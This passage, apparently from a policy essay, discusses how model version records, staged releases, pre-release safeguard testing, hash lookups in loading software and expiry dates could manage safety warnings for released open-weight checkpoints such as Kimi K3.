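A new version record doesn't change the copies people already have, so testing is most useful before the weights are released. Casper and colleagues discuss staged releases, in which the maintainer first offers limited access and can change its plans if it finds a problem. Moonshot had the chance to change its plans for Kimi K3. A rule against releasing the weights until the model passed specified tests would have given the company a reason to act on the British and American testers' findings, provided the tests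 covered safeguards as well as ability.

Once a checkpoint is in circulation, a record can at most make a warning easy to find. Software that loads models could compute a checkpoint's hash, look up its record and show a message if the version is affected or a safer one exists. This check wouldn't work on offline computers or for people who turn it off. It would also miss compressed or fine-tuned copies unless their makers had listed the parent checkpoint. But it would reach users who download a model and never return to its page.

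Records need expiry dates because attacks improve while the checkpoint stays the same. In the constructed example, version 1.1 would lose its "recommended" status after six months unless someone repeated the tests with current attacks, or sooner if a researcher reported a new jailbreak that worked. Its status would then become "needs retesting", which is fairer than "unsafe" when nobody has found a new problem. Models abandoned by their maintainers would also lose their recommendation without anyone having to act.
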